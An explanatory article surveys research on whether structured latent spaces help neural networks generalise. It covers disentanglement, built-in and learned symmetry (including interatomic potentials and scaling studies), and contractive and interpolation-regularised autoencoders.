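# Do structured or interpretable latent spaces help neural networks generalise?

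## What a structured latent space is and why it might help

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a code or latent, from which its later layers compute the output. The network's latent space is the set of all possible codes. Many researchers have argued that networks generalise better (stay accurate on inputs outside their training data) when this space has a clean structure, for example when one number holds an object's colour and another its size. The evidence supports the narrower claim that structure helps when it fits the task and still holds on the new inputs. A simple predictor can recover the properties of unfamiliar images almost without error if it receives codes that separate those properties perfectly. But networks trained on images rarely produce codes that stay this well separated on unfamiliar images. Being readable to people also does not by itself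 make a code generalise better.

### Codes for coloured shapes

A simple dataset might contain small pictures, each showing one coloured shape on a plain background. The pictures differ in five properties, which researchers call factors of variation: shape, colour, size, horizontal position and vertical position. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels contains 12,288 numbers, although five would be enough to describe it.

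An encoder is the part of a network that maps a picture to its latent, say a list of ten numbers. A decoder maps the latent back to a picture. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce the input. The ten numbers must carry everything the decoder needs, so training favours latents that keep what varies between pictures and drop what is constant. The encoder can spread colour across all ten numbers as long as the decoder can recover it, so training does not favour keeping colour in one number.

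The variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds some pressure towards order. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over latents, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where x is the picture, z the latent, q the encoder's distribution and p(x | z) the decoder's. The first term rewards faithful reproduction. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from a fixed one, p(z), usually a bell curve whose coordinates are independent of each other. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. A larger β buys more regular latents at the price of worse pictures.

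To test whether a latent space contains information about colour, researchers freeze the network and train a small classifier or regressor, called a probe, to predict colour from the latents. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language processing, points out that a good score shows that a property is present in the latents but doesn't show whether the network uses it. Probes also recover a good deal of information from randomised networks, and a flexible probe can memorise its training labels.

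Two networks can fit the same training pictures equally well but disagree about new ones. Anything other than the data that leads a learner to favour one possible solution over another is called an inductive bias. Dittadi's (2023) doctoral thesis, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, uses Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of the term and notes that the bias can come from the architecture, the training objective or the optimisation procedure. Requiring the latent space to be structured is one such bias.

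### Kinds of structure

The most studied kind of structure is disentanglement, in which each factor has its own coordinate or group of coordinates. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) illustrate the idea in the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* with 3D Shapes, a set of rendered rooms that each contain one object and vary in six factors: the object's size, shape and colour, the colours of the wall and floor, and the viewing angle. The coordinate for object shape should change when the shape changes, but not when only the wall colour does. A representation that is invariant to wall colour would instead discard that information altogether. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, preferred separating factors to invariance because it is hard to know in advance which factors a later task will need.

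Symmetry is a more exact notion. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, describe a grid on which an object moves in four directions, reappears at the opposite edge when it leaves, and changes colour in steps around a circle of hues. These changes form what mathematicians call a group: they can follow one another in any sequence, and each has an inverse. Write w for the state of this world, g for one of the changes and f for the map from states to latents. The requirement, equivariance, is

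f(g · w) = g · f(w)

In words, moving the object and then encoding it gives the same latent as encoding it first and then applying the matching move to the latent. The latent space counts as disentangled if it splits into subspaces that are each affected by only one subgroup of changes. Some properties cannot be split this way. Turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from the same turns in reverse order, so rotations in three dimensions must share a single subspace.

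Other researchers care about geometry, meaning distances and directions. Similar pictures might have nearby latents, or classes might occupy separate regions with few latents between them. A latent might also be a sum of vectors, one for "red", one for "square" and so on, with the directions for different factors at right angles. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) studies this additive structure.

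Finally, a latent space can have structure at the level of single units. In a sparse code, only a few units are active for any one input. A unit is nameable if it responds to something people have a word for. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) measured nameability in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They marked the image regions where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, compared those regions with areas that people had labelled "dog", "red" or "wheel", and counted the unit as a detector if the overlap passed a threshold.

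### Structured does not mean readable

The symmetry definition does not guarantee that a person could interpret the resulting latent space. Higgins and colleagues allow the two position axes to sit at any angle to the horizontal and vertical. They also note that the group of changes may split into subgroups that mix colour with position. A latent space built on such a split would satisfy the definition, but someone inspecting one of its subspaces would see colour and position changing together. Higgins and colleagues call such splits possible but not natural, and leave finding the natural ones to later work.

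Zhou and colleagues separated the two properties by experiment. They trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognise scenes, then randomly rotated the space of one of its 256-unit layers so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The rotation preserved every distance and angle, but the number of distinct concepts detected by individual units fell by 80%. In a related test, they retrained the upper layers of a scene classifier, once on the original layer and once on a rotated one. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original layer and 51.7% with the rotated one. A small difference is expected, since the next layer can learn to undo a rotation and the test pictures were ordinary. The experiment therefore shows that a network can do without nameable units in familiar conditions, but it didn't test whether they help with unusual combinations.

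Readable units can also be idle. A unit that tracks hue perfectly contributes nothing to a task that asks only for shape.

### Kinds of generalisation

"Generalises better" is just as loose a phrase as "structured". With the coloured shapes, it could refer to any of these tests:

| Kind | Training pictures | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | A random sample of all pictures | Other pictures from the same pool |
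| Sample efficiency | The same pool, with very few labels | How few labels reach a given accuracy |
| Compositional generalisation | Small hearts, large squares | Large hearts, small squares |
| Extrapolation | Small and medium hearts | Large hearts |
| Transfer | Computer-drawn shapes | Photographs of real objects, or a new task |

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues built test sets along these lines in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021). They also tested interpolation, where the missing values lie between those in the training data. Each split used about 30% of the images for training and 70% for testing. Models that did well on the random split often did much worse on the others, so a good ordinary test score is poor evidence for the more ambitious kinds of generalisation.

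Sample efficiency and generalisation to new combinations of factors can overlap. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) describes a network with a layer of competing units, which produces latents that directly show the category of each factor. A new classifier trained on those latents with only 100 examples reached an average score of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Those examples covered less than 2% of the possible factor combinations, so most combinations were new to the classifier. However, the task was a linear function of the factors, which is close to the most favourable case for such latents.

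### The argument for structure

The idea has roots in the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton introduced distributed representations, in which many units jointly encode each item. Later work builds on the version in a 2012 review by Bengio and colleagues, who hypothesised that some representations help learning more than others because they entangle the factors behind the data less. They argued that what a learner finds out about one factor mostly carries over to many settings of the others. They cited two transfer-learning competitions in 2011, both won by methods that learn representations. Those wins show that learned representations transfer, but not that separating the factors was the reason. In 2026, Uselis and colleagues still described the evidence linking disentanglement to compositional generalisation as mixed.

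Spelled out, the argument is a chain of four claims:

1. The world has the structure, so that colour, shape and position really do vary separately.
2. The latent space captures that structure.
3. The structure still holds when the encoder receives inputs unlike its training data.
4. Whatever reads the latents makes use of it.

If all four are true, the gain can be very large. If each of the five factors has ten possible values, they can combine into 10⁵ = 100,000 different pictures, but there are only 5 × 10 = 50 factor values. A learner that treats every combination as a separate case needs examples of all 100,000, while one that treats each factor separately, recognising a colour whatever the shape, needs to see only the 50 values. A sixth factor with ten values would raise the number of combinations to a million but the number of values only to 60.

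As few as 46 pictures might be enough, less than 0.05% of the total. We can start from one picture and change a single factor at a time, which takes 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 pictures when each factor has ten values. Uselis and colleagues analyse this design for factors with two values each. Ten pictures could display all 50 values, since each picture shows five, but every colour would then always come with the same shape, and there would be no way to tell colour from shape using the data.

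This is the best case, because it assumes that the answer depends on the factors in some orderly way. If the task were to decide whether a picture is on an arbitrary list of 50,000 combinations, the learner would still have to see the list, even with the separated code.

### Where the chain breaks

Each of the four claims can be false. Wang and colleagues undermine the first with the example of a lamp casting the shadow of a swinging pendulum. The lamp's position and the pendulum's angle together determine where the shadow falls and how long it is, so a code that treats all of these factors as independent misrepresents the scene.

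The second claim fails more often, since unlabelled data alone do not determine which separated code is the right one. Training can also drop a factor. Dittadi trained VAEs with β = 4 on images of a cube in a robotics scene, and some of them did not encode the cube's rotation. Their decoders produced a cylinder of the right colour in the right place, roughly what a cube looks like when averaged over all its rotations. The rotation changed so few pixels that encoding it would have increased the heavier penalty more than it reduced the reconstruction error.

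A network can also produce good output when its internal structure is poor. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the others from gradient descent, the standard training method. The evolved network represented the picture's regularities in reusable parts, while the networks trained by gradient descent split them into disconnected pieces that interfered with each other. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this fracturing hurts generalisation wherever training data are sparse. This remains a hypothesis for large models, since each network in the comparison draws only one image.

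Schott and colleagues found most of the problems with the third claim. They trained more than 2,000 models, covering 17 approaches, to predict the factors in images from four datasets. Performance fell on combinations and values outside the training data, although on 3D Shapes the models did fairly well at everything except extrapolation. When an image showed a size beyond the training range, models predicted one closer to the training average, but their predictions of familiar factors in the same image stayed mostly accurate. When Schott and colleagues replaced the learned latents with ideal ones that separated the factors correctly even on the test images, the readout scored at least 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reading out the factors was therefore easy given correct latents, and the weak point was the encoders that produced them.

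That readout only had to report the factors, not combine them. In *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space*, Schwarcz (2026) tests the fourth claim by examining what remains difficult when the relevant variables are already known. In his simulated task, the observations depend on how several variables interact, and he measures how much those interactions contribute to performance. Even with the relevant variables known, Echo State Networks, which are recurrent networks whose internal connections stay random and fixed, fell short of the best possible result, and their confidence did not match their accuracy. A method that learned the interactions together with the variables' values did generalise to new combinations.

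### Imposed structure and found structure

Some researchers build structure into a network's latent space, through the architecture or the training objective, and compare the network with one that lacks that structure. Others look for structure in networks that are already trained. Both approaches are informative, but only the first can test whether structure causes better generalisation, and only if the networks are otherwise alike.

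Structure found in a trained network may not explain its good performance, because something else may produce both. Zhou and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors also tended to have features that worked better on other image collections. But when they added batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, to AlexNet, the number of detectors dropped markedly while accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%. Uselis and colleagues also report a correlation, between additive structure in large vision models and success on unseen combinations. They prove that, under certain assumptions about training, a model that generalises in this way must have such structure. The proof doesn't show that the structure is sufficient, so adding it to a model that fails may not fix the model.

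Switching off units in a finished network does not settle the question either, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, explain. It shows what this particular network loses, and cannot show whether a network trained without such units would have been worse off. Several units may also duplicate each other, so that removing one of them changes little. Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened during training. They scored each unit's class selectivity as

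(m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and m₂ its average for all the others. A unit that fires only for cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to everything scores 0. They then added the average score to the training objective, with a weight that either rewarded selectivity or punished it.

Their tests used ordinary held-out images, so they measure same-distribution accuracy, not generalisation to new combinations. Nameable units were largely unnecessary for this accuracy. Penalising selectivity raised the accuracy of ResNet18 on the Tiny ImageNet dataset by more than 2%. ResNet20 on CIFAR10 lost only about 2% when its average selectivity fell to a twentieth of the usual level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network and dataset they tried.

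## Symmetry built into networks

Researchers can build a symmetry into a network exactly, which they can rarely do with other kinds of structure. If they know that turning or shifting an input changes the right answer in a predictable way, they can design a network whose latents and outputs change in that way whatever its weights are. Most of the evidence comes from physics and chemistry, where the symmetries are laws of nature and building them in greatly reduces the training data needed. Researchers disagree about whether symmetry is still worth building in when data and computing power are plentiful.

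### Group actions and equivariance

A group of changes acts on a set of inputs when each change g turns an input x into another input, gx. The change that does nothing must leave x as it is, and making change h and then change g must have the same effect as the single combined change gh. Equivariance can hold for any function f from inputs to outputs, not only for a map from states to latents. It requires

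f(gx) = g′f(x)

for every x and every g, where g′ is the matching change to the output. The prime is there because inputs and outputs are often different kinds of object.

If g shifts a photograph three pixels to the right, a network that marks which pixels belong to a cat should shift its output by the same amount, so g′ is also a shift. If the network only detects whether the photograph contains a cat, its output should stay the same, so g′ does nothing and the network is invariant. Convolutional layers apply one small filter at every position, which makes them equivariant to shifts except near the edges of the picture.

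For a molecule, x is a list of atoms with their positions, and g might be a rotation. The molecule's energy does not depend on its orientation, so for energy g′ does nothing. The force on each atom has a direction, so it has to rotate with the molecule.

Designers get this behaviour by using only operations that respect the symmetry. The simplest method is to compute everything from distances and angles, which rotation leaves alone. Other networks store arrows, or more complicated directional quantities called tensors, in their latents and combine them by products that rotate correctly. If the first layer satisfies f₁(gx) = g′f₁(x) and the second satisfies f₂(g′z) = g″f₂(z), then

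f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g′f₁(x)) = g″f₂(f₁(x))

and the same argument covers any number of layers. The latents of such a network are structured at every layer, since rotating the molecule changes them in a way that the designer chose. The derivation makes no mention of the weights or the training data.

### Why averaging over the group removes error

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved that making a model respect a true symmetry lowers its expected error by a definite amount. Earlier theory had only lowered the upper limit on the error, so ordinary training could still have done just as well in practice.

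Their proof starts from any predictor f and averages it over the group:

(Qf)(x) = average over all g of g′⁻¹f(gx)

The operator Q transforms the input, applies the predictor f, undoes the transformation on the prediction, and averages the results over all the transformations. The averaged predictor Qf is always equivariant, and averaging leaves an already equivariant predictor unchanged. Any f is therefore the sum of Qf and a remainder f⊥ that averages to zero under Q.

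Now suppose that the group does not change the distribution of inputs, so that a rotated molecule is as likely to turn up as the original. Then the two parts are at right angles, in the sense that their product averages to zero over the inputs. The true target f* is equivariant, so it lies entirely in the space of equivariant functions. Pythagoras's theorem gives

E‖f*(X) − f(X)‖² = E‖f*(X) − Qf(X)‖² + E‖f⊥(X)‖²

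The last term is error in a part of function space where the target can have no component. Averaging removes that term without changing the other.

This holds for neural networks as well as linear models, and it explains why averaging predictions over transformed copies of a test input tends to help. However, the problem must actually have the symmetry. The comparison is also between a predictor and its own average, so it doesn't directly apply to two networks with different architectures and separate training runs.

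### An example with ten inputs

Suppose ten inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the target is some multiple of their sum plus noise of variance 1. Swapping inputs does not change the target, so the symmetry group contains every reordering of them. A linear predictor that respects this symmetry must give every input the same weight, which leaves one weight to learn instead of ten.

For least squares with d free weights and n samples, the expected excess risk (the squared error over and above the noise) is

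d / (n − d − 1)

With 30 samples, the model with ten free weights has an excess risk of 10/19 ≈ 0.53. The model with one shared weight has an excess risk of 1/28 ≈ 0.036, about fifteen times lower.

Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem covers a slightly different procedure, in which the learner fits all ten weights and then averages them. Averaging removes nine of the ten dimensions of weight space, for a gain of 9/19 = 0.47. The remaining error is 1/19 = 0.053, a little worse than fitting one weight from the start. The gain is smaller for a weaker symmetry. If the group only flips the sign of one input, averaging removes one dimension and the gain is 1/19. The gain also shrinks with more data, and with 1,000 samples the full symmetry would give only 9/989, or 0.009.

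The calculation also gives the extra error caused by a wrong symmetry. Suppose the true weights are not all equal, and let B be the sum of their squared differences from their mean. The shared-weight model cannot represent those differences, so they act like extra noise of variance B. Its excess risk becomes B + (1 + B)/28, while the free model's stays at 10/19. The shared-weight model therefore does worse when B exceeds 9/19, about 0.47. With 1,000 samples the threshold drops to 0.009, so an approximate symmetry that helps when there is little data can increase the error when there is more.

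Training and test inputs come from the same distribution here, so the example is about sample efficiency, not generalisation to unfamiliar kinds of input.

### Learning the forces between atoms

Chemists simulate molecules and materials by repeatedly computing the force on every atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers train networks, called machine-learned interatomic potentials, to imitate them. Each training example requires one of these slow calculations, which makes sample efficiency valuable.

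*E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian et al., 2021) introduced NequIP, whose latents contain tensors that rotate with the molecule. NequIP outperformed existing models with up to a thousand times less training data. This result greatly improved the reputation of equivariant networks, but many of the existing models also respected rotational symmetry, so the thousandfold figure doesn't compare networks that have symmetry with networks that lack it. Most symmetry-aware models of the time used only quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, and NequIP added directional information to the latents.

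An alternative to a special architecture is data augmentation, or training an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the examples. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a recent move towards data augmentation in large generative models. Its main example is AlphaFold 3, a predictor of molecular structures, which dropped the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2.

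### Can augmentation catch up?

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* They simulated rigid objects colliding under gravity, with 400,000 trajectories of 96 time steps each, and trained networks to predict where the objects would be one step later. They compared a standard transformer with one of similar design that was equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections.

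Brehmer and colleagues compared an equivariant network with a standard transformer. With a fixed training budget of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, the equivariant network needed far less data. Data augmentation closed this gap once the standard transformer had passed over the same data thousands of times. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network still did better. Its error was about half that of the standard transformer at every budget between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations. However, these budgets are theoretical operation counts. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently.

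Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building in symmetry grows with the budget, rather than staying constant as it would if the error were halved at every budget. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecules, using each once, and fitted the error as a power of the amount of data or compute. A larger exponent means that the error falls faster.

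| Network | Directional information | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Fall in error with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Raw positions, no rotational symmetry | 0.31 | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.39 | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.75 | 0.40 | 60% |

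Augmenting the data with rotated copies did not change the trend. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the plain network for 100 passes over 1% of the data. Without rotated copies, it overfitted and stopped following its power law. With rotated copies, it returned to its earlier exponent of about 0.14, and eSEN's lead over it kept growing. Penalising the network for breaking the symmetry also left the compute exponent unchanged.

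Symmetry alone can't explain these exponents. GemNet-OC and EGNN both respect rotational symmetry, yet their exponents differ by half, and GemNet-OC has the better one even though it doesn't store vectors. Giving eSEN higher-order tensors also improved its exponent, although eSEN is equivariant at any order. Some of the advantage must come from how much geometry the latents can express. The plain network was also a fairly basic point of comparison, because the ordinary transformers that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried were unstable in training.

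A stronger model without built-in rotational symmetry does much better. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) compares eSEN, which has the symmetry built in, with a 190-million-parameter version of PET, the Point-Edge Transformer, which learns it from rotated examples. On SPICE, a dataset of drug-like molecules and peptides, PET had the lower energy error on all seven test subsets and the lower force error on five. For molecules from the PubChem database, the force error was 3.53 millielectronvolts per ångström for PET and 4.21 for eSEN. For water, it was 3.05 for PET and 2.50 for eSEN. PET trained for three times as many passes over the data, but Bigi and colleagues estimate from running speeds that the total compute was about the same.

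They also trained a PET model with 730 million parameters on three large materials databases. On a benchmark for predicting which crystals are stable, it scored 0.924 to eSEN's 0.925, where 1 is perfect. They averaged PET's predictions over a grid of rotations for this test, though this mattered only for the measure of optimised crystal shapes.

So rotational symmetry is no longer necessary for top accuracy in this field, given enough data. This is consistent with the growing gap in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments, which compared eSEN with a simpler network on a single pass through the data. Neither study compares two networks that differ only in symmetry. *MatRIS* (2026) describes equivariant models as still the most accurate on various benchmarks but computationally demanding, and unconstrained models as competitive.

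Even the "unconstrained" PET has built-in symmetry for translations and for the order in which the atoms are listed. Bigi and colleagues explain why by estimating how many transformed copies a network would need in order to learn each symmetry. For rotations of an atom's surroundings, they estimate about 20,000, which a large dataset can supply. But 30 neighbouring atoms can be listed in 30! orders, or more than 10³², which no dataset could cover.

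### What approximate symmetry costs

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scores models on how exactly they respect rotational symmetry. Models with built-in symmetry scored above 0.98, mostly 1.000, while PET and two other unconstrained families scored close to zero. The score measures only exactness, and a small violation may have no practical effect. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) found that PET's violations had little effect on most of the physical quantities they computed with it. Larger PET models were also more accurate and more nearly symmetric.

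Sometimes a small violation does change the outcome. Titanium atoms in a body-centred cubic arrangement are in an unstable balance. In an equivariant model, symmetry makes the net force on each atom exactly zero, so a search for the lowest-energy structure that starts there stays there. Bigi and colleagues found that PET's slight asymmetries moved the crystal into a more stable form. They consider this harmless and possibly useful, but it can cause errors in software that uses a crystal's symmetry to choose what to calculate. When they used PET to adjust 256,963 crystal structures, 70% kept their original symmetry under the usual tolerance of 0.01 ångström, and 88% did under 0.1 ångström.

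A network with exact symmetry can still generalise poorly if its latents leave out components that the answer needs. To save computation, designers limit the tensors in the latents to a maximum angular order, which measures how finely a quantity can vary with direction. Abbott and colleagues fitted MACE, an equivariant model, to electronic properties of a slightly disordered gold crystal, with components up to order six. They trained it on one structure of 64 atoms and tested it on 99 others. The model fitted and generalised on the components whose order its latents represented directly. It could build some of the higher-order components from products of lower ones, and it fitted those in training, but on new structures it often did no better than predicting zero.

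### Symmetry learned in the latent space

Pictures of objects pose a harder problem, because the designer seldom has a formula for what a change in the world does to the pixels. Researchers can try to train the encoder to be equivariant instead. The usual target is a linear version of the symmetry definition by Higgins and colleagues, which *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) sets out formally. It adds that every change must act on the latents as a matrix. If h is the encoder and h(x) = (z₁, …, z_K), with one part for each subgroup, then a combined change g = (g₁, …, g_K) must give

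h(gx) = (ρ₁(g₁)z₁, …, ρ_K(g_K)z_K)

where each ρₖ(gₖ) is a matrix that acts only on its own subspace.

Tonnaer tested such latents in a thesis chapter, *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations*, based largely on a 2023 paper. One dataset, Arrow, contains 4,096 pictures of a coloured arrow, one for each combination of 64 hues and 64 orientations. The latent space has one circle for hue and another for orientation. Turning the arrow by 90 degrees should move the latent a quarter of the way around the orientation circle without changing its position on the hue circle.

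There is good reason to expect such a code to generalise, because new pictures can result from familiar changes. Suppose the training pictures include red arrows in most orientations but yellow arrows only pointing up. A yellow arrow pointing down is new, but the half turn and the switch from red to yellow that produce it are both familiar.

Tonnaer trained a VAE with strong supervision. The training pictures came in batches of 32, and each picture came with the exact transformation that linked it to the first picture in its batch. Tonnaer applied the inverse of each transformation to the matching latent and added a penalty for how widely the results scattered. With a perfectly equivariant encoder, the results would all be the same point. This much supervision was meant to ensure that the latents had the right structure on the training data, so that the experiment would test generalisation.

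Tonnaer withheld every picture in which both factors fell in the first part of their range, and varied the size of that part so that between about 1.5% and 77% of all pictures were missing. With up to a quarter missing, the encoder's equivariance score barely worsened. At a quarter, the latents of new combinations were slightly out of line with the grid of familiar ones, but the overall layout was intact. With more missing, the layout began to break up and the latents of new combinations overlapped with those of training pictures. The decoder did worse than the encoder. The arrows it drew became distorted, and eventually neither their colour nor their direction was recognisable.

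Symmetry training had some advantage over ordinary VAE-based disentanglement on one of four datasets, measured by the model's estimate of how probable the unseen pictures were. On dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes, Tonnaer withheld all squares in one half of the picture. The model reconstructed them in the right place but as the wrong shape. On 3D Shapes, it reconstructed oblong objects in unseen colours with the correct colour but mostly as spheres. It failed altogether on factor values entirely outside the training range.

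### Why one symmetry holds everywhere and the other may not

In an equivariant architecture, f(gx) = g′f(x) holds for every input and every setting of the weights, so training cannot break it. If a rotation-equivariant network predicts the right forces for a molecule in one orientation, it predicts the right forces in every orientation, including any that were absent from the training data. A wrong prediction is likewise wrong in every orientation. The guarantee covers only the transformations in the group, so rotational equivariance does not ensure correct predictions for a molecule with a different chemical composition.

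A learned symmetry is a property of a network's particular weights, and training checks it only on the training images. Tonnaer's penalty is a sum over training batches. None of them contains a yellow arrow pointing down, so the penalty can reach zero however the encoder represents that image. The encoder may still place it correctly, since networks tend to vary smoothly between familiar inputs. That would be consistent with the good results when few combinations were missing. Data augmentation has the same limitation in principle. It works well for molecules because researchers can rotate any training example exactly and with little computation, so the training data can cover the full range of rotations.

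For most factors in pictures, the original pixels do not determine how the picture changes when the factor does. Turning a solid object, for example, brings a hidden side into view. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift*, note that the action on the inputs is usually unavailable, and they propose learning it from pairs of examples that differ in one factor. They also point out that some factors, such as size, do not form a group. Making the largest object in a dataset bigger should not turn it into the smallest, as a cyclic group would require. Tonnaer still represented size and position on circles for dSprites and 3D Shapes, which may have contributed to the poor results there. This cannot explain the failures on Arrow, where colour and orientation are cyclic.

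## Autoencoders trained for smooth or regular latent spaces

Training an encoder to respect a symmetry requires knowing which transformation links one input to another. Without that knowledge, researchers can train for a more general property, such as latents that change little when the input changes, or latent distances that match distances in the data. Autoencoders trained this way have often produced better features than plain ones. However, feeding a plain autoencoder noisy inputs produced much of the same gain, so the geometry of the latent space may not have caused the improvement. LeJEPA, a recent method, pushes latents towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. In most of the 2026 tests on images, spreading the latents out mattered more than making their distribution exactly Gaussian.

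### Why good reconstruction leaves the latents disordered

The reconstruction error depends only on g(f(x)), the result of encoding an input with f and decoding it with g. If we replace the encoder by φ(f(x)) and the decoder by g(φ⁻¹(z)), where φ is any invertible function on the latent space, every reconstruction stays the same, even if φ stretches some regions and squeezes others. We therefore can't tell from a low error which of these latent spaces training found. We also learn little from it about what the decoder does with latents between those of the training examples.

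Suppose each input is a single number x, the position in centimetres of a dot on an 8 cm ruler. One autoencoder uses x itself as its latent z. Another encodes x as its cube root and decodes z as z³. Both reconstruct x perfectly, but the second gives dots at 0, 1 and 8 cm the evenly spaced latents 0, 1 and 2. The midpoint of the latents for 0 and 8 cm is 1, which decodes to 1 cm, not 4 cm. A dot at 3.375 cm has the latent 1.5, equally far from the latents for 1 cm and 8 cm, although the dot is much closer to 1 cm.

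The decoder itself contains the information needed to correct these distances. Its Jacobian J(z) is the matrix of rates at which each output number changes with each latent coordinate. A small latent step dz changes the output by about J dz, and the squared length of that change is

‖J dz‖² = dzᵀ(JᵀJ)dz

The matrix JᵀJ is called the pull-back metric because it carries distances from the data back to the latent space. For the cube decoder, J = 3z² and JᵀJ = 9z⁴. A latent step of 0.01 moves the dot by about 0.0075 cm at z = 0.5 and by about 0.12 cm at z = 2. Adding up these small movements gives 1 cm from z = 0 to z = 1 and 7 cm from z = 1 to z = 2, which are the true distances.

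When the latent space has several dimensions, the shortest path by this measure may be curved. A straight line may also cross a region where no real inputs are encoded. Training never constrained the decoder there, so neither its output nor the pull-back metric is reliable.

### Penalising the encoder's sensitivity

Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, introduced the contractive autoencoder. It minimises

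Σₓ [L(x, g(f(x))) + λ‖J_f(x)‖²]

where L is the reconstruction error and J_f is the Jacobian of the encoder, not the decoder. The penalty is the sum of the squares of all its entries, (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)², where hⱼ is the j-th latent coordinate. By itself it would make the latent constant. Reconstruction works against this, but only for the kinds of variation that occur in the training data. The encoder should therefore stay sensitive to those and ignore the rest.

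Rifai and colleagues trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on unlabelled images. They then used the encoder's weights as the starting point for a classifier and trained the whole network on labelled images. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) and everyday objects (greyscale CIFAR-10).

| Autoencoder | MNIST error | Greyscale CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.78% | 55.47% |
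| With weight decay | 1.68% | 55.03% |
| With inputs randomly set to zero | 1.57% | 49.03% |
| With Gaussian noise on inputs | 1.18% | 54.81% |
| Contractive | 1.14% | 47.86% |

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, is a good control because it is identical to the contractive penalty for a linear encoder. The two differ for the S-shaped units used here, because these units can also become insensitive to their input by staying close to 0 or 1. Weight decay achieved less than a sixth of the contractive penalty's improvement on MNIST and even less on CIFAR-10, so small weights can't explain the result.

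Noise is a more serious rival explanation. On MNIST, the contractive autoencoder beat an autoencoder trained with Gaussian noise by 0.04 percentage points, or four of the 10,000 test digits. The gap may be small because the two methods have closely related objectives. Rifai and colleagues show that adding a little Gaussian noise is approximately the same as penalising the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction, g(f(x)). On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise hardly helped, but randomly setting inputs to zero gained 6.4 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the contractive autoencoder.

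Rifai and colleagues also found a strong correlation between a small encoder Jacobian and a low final error. However, the networks they compared had different training objectives, so something else about those objectives may have both shrunk the Jacobian and lowered the error. All the test images came from the same distribution as the training images. On seven further tasks with digits and rectangles, networks with two contractive layers did better than networks with three denoising layers on four and worse on three.

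### Making in-between latents decode to realistic inputs

By 2018, when Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues published *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*, they could refer to this kind of pretraining as something done in the past. Their concern was interpolation. Given two inputs with latents z₁ and z₂, they decoded the mixture

x̂_α = g(αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂)

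and trained a second network, the critic, to estimate α from the decoded image. They kept α between 0 and 0.5, since the critic could not otherwise tell α from 1 − α. The autoencoder minimises

‖x − g(f(x))‖² + λ‖d(x̂_α)‖²

where d is the critic's estimate. The second term is small when the critic takes the mixture for an unmixed image. They called the method ACAI, for adversarially constrained autoencoder interpolation.

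They measured interpolation on pictures of a line running from the centre of the image at some angle. A good interpolation between two pictures turns the line steadily from one angle to the other by the shortest route. They also trained a single-layer classifier on the latents of real images, without using its errors to train the encoder. The table gives the classifier's accuracy with 256 latent coordinates on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and with 1,024 on CIFAR-10.

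| Autoencoder | Interpolation between lines | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Unrealistic in between | 22.7% | 51.6% |
| Dropout on latents | Abrupt jump | 25.1% | 49.4% |
| Denoising | Often one image fading into the other | 77.9% | 60.7% |
| Variational | Realistic, but by an indirect route | 66.3% | 51.4% |
| Adversarial | Smooth, but poor in the middle | 22.8% | 42.9% |
| ACAI | Realistic and smooth | 85.1% | 64.0% |

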